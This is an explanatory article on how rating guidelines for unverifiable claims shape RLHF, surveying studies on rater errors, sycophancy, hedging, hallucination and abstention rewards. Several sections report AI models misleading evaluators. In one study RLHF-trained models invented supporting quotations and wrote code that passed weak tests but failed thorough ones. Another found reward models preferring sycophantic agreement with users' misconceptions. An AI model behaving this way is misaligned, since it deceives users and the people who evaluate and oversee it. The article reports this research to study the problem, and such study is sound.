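### Asking about accuracy directly

Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores of raters who had first marked errors in each text with those of raters who had never seen the list of error types. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. The researchers conclude that looking for particular errors first makes raters give them more weight. They didn't compare different guidelines.

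If so, a guideline could give accuracy more weight by having raters look for false claims before they choose an answer, as WebGPT's guideline did with unsupported claims. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so someone who disliked a text might have marked more errors and scored it lower, which would produce the same pattern. Even if looking for errors first does help, it helps only with errors that raters notice.

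In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested more directly whether asking about accuracy separately helps. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected them by hand where necessary. Some versions were correct, and others contained invented names, wrong numbers, bad advice or poor English. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

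The team recruited 377 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them compare answers in pairs. A second group of 20 "experts" compared a sample of 200 pairs under the same instructions. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but the team hadn't chosen them for knowledge of particular subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every version starts at 1,000 points and gains points when raters prefer it. The expected share of comparisons that answer A wins against answer B, counting a tie as half a win, is:

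1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Some of the ratings were as follows:

| Version of the answer | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but with grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

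By the formula, the online workers would choose an answer with several major errors over a correct answer half as long about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for the experts.

The online workers' ratings are all fairly close to 1,000, the rating that random clicking would produce, so many of these workers may have paid little attention, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. But carelessness alone wouldn't make them favour long answers.

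Wu and Aji then had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of choosing the better answer overall. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve the online workers' judgements. On accuracy, the workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, so they would choose the correct one only about 51 percent of the time.

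A more detailed rating form doesn't necessarily help. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers on several criteria over three rounds. They tended to judge dense answers with many references as good, even if the references were irrelevant or not credible, and they overlooked some factual errors. They also reduced the detailed criteria to simpler impressions. A company that adds an accuracy rating to its form may therefore get another score for how well-informed the answer looks.

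### Raters who know the subject

Wu and Aji's experts would choose a correct full-length answer over a full-length one with several major errors about 83 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the online workers. The experts spent only about two minutes on each comparison. The questions were general and the experts weren't specialists, so they may have done better mainly because they took more care.

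Xu, Song and colleagues hired people with degrees and experience in seven fields, including biology, law and history, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). These specialists compared pairs of long answers, written by Reddit users or a version of GPT-3, to questions from their own field. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained every choice in a paragraph.

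Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that WebGPT's raters had written. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and WebGPT's raters in 20 of theirs. The specialists were also twice as likely to base their choice on whether the answer was complete. One specialist marked an answer down for suggesting that blood thinners break up blood clots, which they can't do. A layperson could easily believe that they do because of the name.

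WebGPT's raters more often based their choice on how concise and specific an answer was. They preferred specific details to general statements, which would favour the squirrel answer with the eleven attempts, although its extra length might count against it. Xu and colleagues point out that laypeople can judge conciseness and specificity much more easily than accuracy.

The comparison isn't quite fair to WebGPT's raters. The two groups judged different questions, and WebGPT's raters didn't have to write explanations. Their explanations were only about a third as long on average, so they had less room to mention accuracy. The explanations also don't show how many errors each group found.

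Specialists also disagreed with one another, with agreement ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because two specialists can both notice that an answer is accurate but incomplete and still disagree about whether accuracy or completeness matters more. For both specialists and laypeople, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

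### Evidence helps, and a wrong explanation hurts

A company can give raters something to read about a subject they don't know. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested which reading material works best. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims as true or false. Half were true, and all came from a game in which people write claims based on Wikipedia meant to fool others.

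The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims and was right 59 percent of the time, not much better than chance. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia and was right 73 percent of the time. A third group read a short explanation by ChatGPT instead of the passages and was right 74 percent of the time. This group took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the group with the passages.

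ChatGPT's explanations had the right verdict for 78 percent of the claims. The workers' accuracy depended heavily on whether it did:

| What workers saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

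When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse at judging claims than people who read nothing. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had mostly noticed that it contradicted itself, so they would have had little sign of error in a consistent one.

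Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim prevented some of these mistakes. But when ChatGPT's original verdict had been right, people had to choose between two persuasive arguments and were right less often. Overall, the two arguments worked no better than the passages.

If the percentages in the table stayed the same, people would judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages whenever the chatbot was right more than about 70 percent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, they would be right 84 percent of the time with explanations and 78 percent with passages. But people given explanations would still accept about two thirds of the chatbot's wrong verdicts. This matters if a company lets raters use one chatbot to check another, because both may be wrong about the same facts. It is a reasonable argument for the bans on AI tools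 that NVIDIA and OpenAI imposed on their raters.

Workers had to judge each claim "true" or "false" even when evidence was missing, though they could say so in a written explanation and give a low confidence rating. One worker checking the claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times wrote, "I didn't find anything about 11 tours, just a couple of them", but still judged it true. The claim was false, but the worker couldn't have known that from the passages.

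*Human-AI Complementarity* confirmed the main result in a larger experiment with sentences from Google's Gemini. On the sentences an AI checker was least sure about, raters who did their own research were right 67 percent of the time. When they also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they saw its reasoning and verdict as well, they were not clearly more accurate than with their own research alone, because the reasoning and verdict helped them when the checker was right and misled them when it was wrong.

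### When every rater has to search

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on crowd fact-checking, describes a task that required raters to look for evidence, unlike many of the tasks described so far. About 600 Americans judged statements by US and Australian politicians. For each statement, they had to use a search engine built into the task and submit the URL of a page that justified their verdict. The search engine left out the websites of the fact-checkers whose verdicts Soprano used for comparison.

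The average of ten workers' ratings was usually higher for statements that experts considered truer. But the workers hardly distinguished ordinary falsehoods from the most outrageous ones, and the differences between neighbouring levels on the American fact-checkers' six-level scale weren't statistically significant.

Individual workers also leaned towards "true", although the sample contained equal numbers of statements at every level of truthfulness. They did so on scales with 3, 6 and 101 levels. A required link shows that the worker found a page, but the worker still has to read it carefully and decide whether it is convincing.

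In a later experiment with 302 workers, Soprano examined which workers made the most mistakes. As expected, workers overestimated how truthful the statements were, especially if they liked the politician. More confident workers were less accurate. The number of correct answers on a short reasoning test didn't predict accuracy, so a company couldn't have used it to select better raters. But only 11 percent of the people who started the task completed it, and they may not be typical.

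In VeriTrail, raters agreed more on claims that none of them had marked as uncertain. This can be consistent with Soprano's result on confidence because VeriTrail compared claims and Soprano compared people. A rater may know fairly well which of their own judgements are shaky and still be too confident overall. A company could therefore use a confidence box to find doubtful claims, but it shouldn't give raters more weight just because they are confident.

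### Practice, bonuses and majority votes

Hosking and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce these errors by using trained raters with the right incentives, or by carefully combining several people's ratings. *Human-AI Complementarity* offers some evidence on practice, bonuses and voting. Its raters completed a short tutorial and passed a quiz, then judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given in late 2023 and early 2024. The team counted a rating as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

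Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later round with people from the same pool, many of whom had practised on earlier tasks. The team attributes the improvement to experience, but weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, which would also have raised the average. Raters in the later round worked more slowly too, at 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first, although the later figure includes groups that had AI help to read.

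Paying raters for accuracy made less difference. The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80 percent of the time. On the sentences the AI checker was least sure about, this raised accuracy from 67.3 to 68.9 percent, which could easily be chance. The gain was larger on the sentences the checker had got wrong, from 61 to 67 percent, but it was only just statistically significant. A bonus can persuade a rater to search for longer, but it can't help if the evidence is behind a paywall or doesn't exist.

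Combining several ratings by majority vote helped more. In the first round, it raised accuracy from 75.1 to 80.6 percent according to the study's main text, or to 84.7 percent according to its appendix. Even the higher figure is below the roughly 90 percent that a majority of five raters would reach if each were right 75 percent of the time and they made their mistakes independently. The raters evidently tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, which a vote can't correct.

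The best results came from dividing the work between people and AI. The AI checker alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The team kept its verdicts on the other sentences and had people vote on those 280 with the help of its search results and quotations. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time. The team chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, so the method might do slightly worse on new sentences. Today's AI checkers are probably better, which would leave fewer sentences for people to judge.

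The raters' instructions let them accept claims that nothing contradicted, so an accuracy of 91 percent doesn't show that they can recognise invented details. If the specially trained raters followed the same rule, the study could have counted a rater as correct for accepting an invented detail.

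## What models learn from ratings of unchecked claims

If raters share a habit for handling claims they cannot check, the reward model can learn it. A short calculation shows how much the guideline could matter.

### Three rules and the rewards they produce

Imagine that users ask many questions like how long squirrels take to give up on a bird feeder, and that raters compare two answers to each. The specific answer ("after eleven attempts") is false with probability *e*. The hedged answer ("it varies, and I have no reliable figure") makes no claim about the number. Raters can establish whether the specific claim is true with probability *d*. When they can, they choose the specific answer if it is true and the hedged one if it isn't. When they can't, they follow the guideline:

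- If unchecked claims pass, the specific answer loses only when it is false and the rater finds out. It wins with probability 1 − *ed*.
- If raters skip the pairs they can't check, only checked pairs remain, and the specific answer wins with probability 1 − *e*.
- If unchecked claims count as false, the specific answer wins only when it is true and the rater confirms it. The probability is *d*(1 − *e*).

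Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns win rates into differences between scores, much as Elo ratings do. If specific answers win with probability *p*, the reward model learns to score them higher than hedged answers by

reward gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If half the specific claims are false and raters can check one in five (*e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2), the results are:

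| What raters do with unchecked claims | How often the specific answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Let them pass | 90% | about +2.2 |
| Skip the comparison | 50% | 0 |
| Count them as false | 10% | about −2.2 |

In RLHF, the same chatbot would therefore learn to state details under the first rule and to avoid them under the third.

If raters could check everything, all three rules would give a win rate of 1 − *e*, which is 50 percent here. Skipping still gives that rate, but with a fifth of the data. Under the other two rules, accuracy has little effect on the win rate when *d* is low. A chatbot whose details are always wrong still wins 80 percent of its comparisons if unchecked claims pass (a gap of +1.4), and one whose details are always right wins only 20 percent if unchecked claims count as false (a gap of −1.4).

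### The price of each rule

When raters accept claims they cannot check, they reward a model for inventing details that are hard to verify. If they count those claims as false instead, a chatbot that correctly names the architect of an obscure railway station gets a lower rating than one that declines to say, and it would learn to state only facts that raters can easily confirm.

The skip rule removes hard topics from the data, so it is less ideal than it looks in the table. For example, a fifth of the claims might be about well-documented subjects, where raters can check everything and 10 percent of claims are false. The rest are about obscure subjects, where raters can check nothing and 60 percent are false. On average, half the claims are still false and raters can still check a fifth of them. But every remaining comparison is about a well-documented subject, where the specific answer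 wins 90 percent of the time, so the gap is +2.2 instead of 0. If the reward model applies that preference to obscure subjects too, it will favour details that are mostly wrong. Google's decision to end the skip rule for Gemini's raters had obvious drawbacks, but keeping the rule would have had a drawback too.

If the guideline has no firm rule and a rater lets an unchecked claim pass with probability *q*, the specific answer wins with probability

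*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*q*

This equals 1 − *e*, the result of full checking, only if *q* is also 1 − *e*, meaning that the rater lets unchecked claims pass exactly as often as they are true. That is hard for a rater who judges by the wording, and Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked more errors when the tone was assertive.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Raters make mistakes even when they check. False claims may be harder to settle than true ones, since a search can confirm a real date but is unlikely to find a page refuting an invented statistic. The two answers may also differ in other ways that raters care about. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the reward model can't tell true claims from false ones and so learns one average gap for all of them. But reward models are built from language models, which have learned many facts and may detect some of the errors that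 raters missed.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

An early experiment tested both raters and a reward model on claims the raters couldn't look up. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that chameleons change colour to blend into any background. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

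- a bare correction
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a convincing agreement with the user, chosen by a reward model as the best of 4,096 attempts

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreement higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreement higher 45 percent of the time. The bare and explained corrections were equally true, so the scores depended on more than truth.

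Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of responses, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. The researchers did not let them use the internet or other fact-checking tools, so they couldn't check ordinary textbook facts they didn't already know. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers made these agreements about as persuasive as they could, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday chatbot use. Sharma and colleagues call their dataset a proof of concept and admit that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

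The reward model also seems to have had information about truth that its scores didn't normally reflect. It was better at picking truthful replies when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. Without that request, it did poorly on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers also told a chatbot to agree with the user and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies, a few of which might correct the user anyway. About 75 percent of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

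Ordinary preference data showed a milder version of the same problem. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed better with the user's views. They estimated that no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest, but truthfulness helped too.

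Newer work suggests this finding needs qualifying. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets and accounted for whether the user was right. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A rater who rewards agreement with a correct statement is doing the job well. The pressure to agree also depended partly on the annotation protocol, so it isn't entirely fixed by human nature, and guidelines may be able to reduce it.

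### More approval without more accuracy

Sharma and colleagues mostly studied what raters and reward models choose. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on such choices and measured whether people then found it harder to spot wrong answers.

The study had two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), it was too long to read carefully in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

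The team trained models for the reading task with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it imitated how the students had tested programs in a pilot study. They had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

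RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

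With the first reward, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On a question about academic journals that are free to read, the untrained model argued vaguely for the wrong answer, while the trained one backed the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator who accepted it wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In programming, the trained model wrote less readable code that passed the students' own tests but failed more thorough ones. Both problems come from limited time. A reader could have looked for the quotations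 in the passage, and a programmer could have written better tests in an afternoon.

A rater's chance of catching an error can change as the model is trained, though the calculation with *e* and *d* treats it as fixed. Students caught about 70 percent of the wrong programs a model wrote before RLHF and 52 percent of those it wrote afterwards. A guideline might therefore work less well on a model's later answers than on its early ones, even with the same raters and time limit.

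Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than the training algorithm. But the main models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete. The team also didn't vary the time limits, so the experiment can't show how much longer people would have needed.

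### Raters and the language of doubt

In the calculation, the hedged answer loses when raters give the specific one the benefit of the doubt. It could also lose because raters dislike hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in four preference datasets, including WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and in a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on them.

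Researchers gave a reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", but no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones like "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. None of these openings could be right or wrong, so the reward model was scoring only the wording. If these scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one would win more than 99 percent of comparisons.

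The bias against hedging was far weaker in the datasets than in the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. They did not favor expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The reward model may have exaggerated a small bias, or it may have scored incomplete sentences oddly.

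Raters sometimes have good reason to dislike hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were right 32 percent of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53 percent. A rater who marked down the hedged answers would often have been marking down wrong ones. This becomes a problem if the chatbot responds by giving the same wrong answers without the hedges.

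Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. When asked how sure they were, the original models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Dropping hedges can mislead users even if the chatbot never claims to be certain. In one experiment, 25 people relied on answers with no stated confidence level nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain". When the chatbot hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

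Ouyang and colleagues suspected the opposite bias in InstructGPT's raters, whom they had told to reward epistemic humility. Perhaps the raters followed that instruction, at least on some questions. But the two teams used different raters and different answers, so a fair test would have people judge the same answers under both kinds of instruction.

### Errors that begin before any rating

Raters can't be the only source of confident errors, because language models make them before anyone has rated an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to continue text. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

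Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a birthday doesn't follow from anything else. If the training text never mentions it, the model can learn that a date belongs in the sentence but not which one. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. They imagine an equal mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one kind from the other. They prove that, roughly,

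error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small for facts like birthdays. If a model has no information about a birthday, it can sort statements about it only slightly better than chance, so it gets nearly half of them wrong. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100 percent when the model writes.

A related result is that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out.

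Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but they argue that developers' tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

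The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10 using written criteria. But Kalai and colleagues think that even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some made-up content. If so, the criteria have much the same weakness as a guideline that lets human raters accept claims they haven't checked.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. But developers choose between models by their test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how looking only at accuracy can lead a developer to reject an improvement. They had four leading models of the time each answer 4,326 factual questions twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention if the two attempts disagreed. All four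 made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, because some of the discarded guesses had been right.

This explanation is compatible with the one about raters. A preference comparison is also a kind of test, and if unchecked claims pass, it rewards guessing more than the benchmarks do, because a wrong guess earns nothing on a benchmark but wins a comparison unless the rater catches it.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

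Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be scored. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence required. If *t* is 75 percent, a mistake loses 3 points. A model with 80 percent confidence should answer, because its score would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 70 percent confidence the average would be −0.2, so the model should say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec vague by contrast.

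Developers can use the same scoring as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, so the model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty size. The paper's own method lets developers set the required confidence without an external system to decide when the model should answer.

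This training uses no raters, because a program compares each answer with a known correct one. *TIAR* (2026) blames RLHF for a confident style that comes at the expense of accuracy, but adds that automatic rewards make guessing worse if they score answers only as right or wrong. Credit for abstaining changes that incentive. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

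*KARL* (2026) explains that credit for abstaining can also teach a model to give up too easily. In a common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If the model gives six wrong answers to a hard question and abstains twice, the abstentions score above average. The model then becomes more likely to abstain next time, even if it could have found the answer with more practice. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

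Making the credit for abstaining smaller doesn't help in such a group. The algorithm divides each attempt's distance from the average by the spread of the group's scores, and both shrink by the same proportion. If mistakes score −1, the two abstentions are reinforced equally whether abstaining scores 0 or −0.9.

KARL trains the model in two stages, first exploring what it can answer and then adjusting when it abstains. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, gives more credit for abstaining on harder questions. Abstaining earns a base credit of 0.2 points when the model's estimated chance of success is 80 percent, and 0.8 points when it is 20 percent. The method reduces this credit when the model starts to abstain too much.

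These methods work best on questions with a known answer. Nobody has an answer key for how many times squirrels try to reach a bird feeder, or for every sentence of a travel guide. For long answers, a developer could base the reward on an automatic fact-checker such as VeriScore. But VeriScore counts missing evidence against a claim, so the reward would resemble the rule that counts unchecked claims as false. The chatbot would then lose credit for some claims that people can find support for.

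### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ enormously in how they handle questions they can't answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

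It therefore ignores the questions that a model answers correctly. Some of the company's results from October and November 2026 were:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

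A model can often guess wrong when it doesn't know the answer and still make few mistakes overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had the best net score, 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is a little over half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. It still led the test because it got so many questions right.

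The figures can't show that Google has better rating guidelines than OpenAI. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium effort. Both rates come from the same model, trained on the same ratings, so something other than the guidelines must explain the difference.

The rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The later 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy. Google's models have changed too. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* found all but three of the models it tested more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, but mainly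 because of its accuracy, and hallucination rates remained high, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

OpenAI and Google may have rewritten their guidelines between these releases. They may also have changed the pretraining data, added rewards for abstaining, replaced more human ratings with AI ones, or adjusted how readily the finished model declines to answer. A gain in knowledge can also affect the rate, because once a model learns the easier facts, the questions it still has to guess at or decline are harder.

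The test also differs from most rating work. It consists of factual questions with known answers, while a rater may see a page of advice with one doubtful number in it. A model could learn to decline factual questions and still invent a detail, such as eleven failed attempts, in an answer about squirrels. To isolate the effect of a guideline, a developer would have to collect ratings of the same answers under two sets of instructions, train two copies of one model on them, and count the invented details in each copy's answers.
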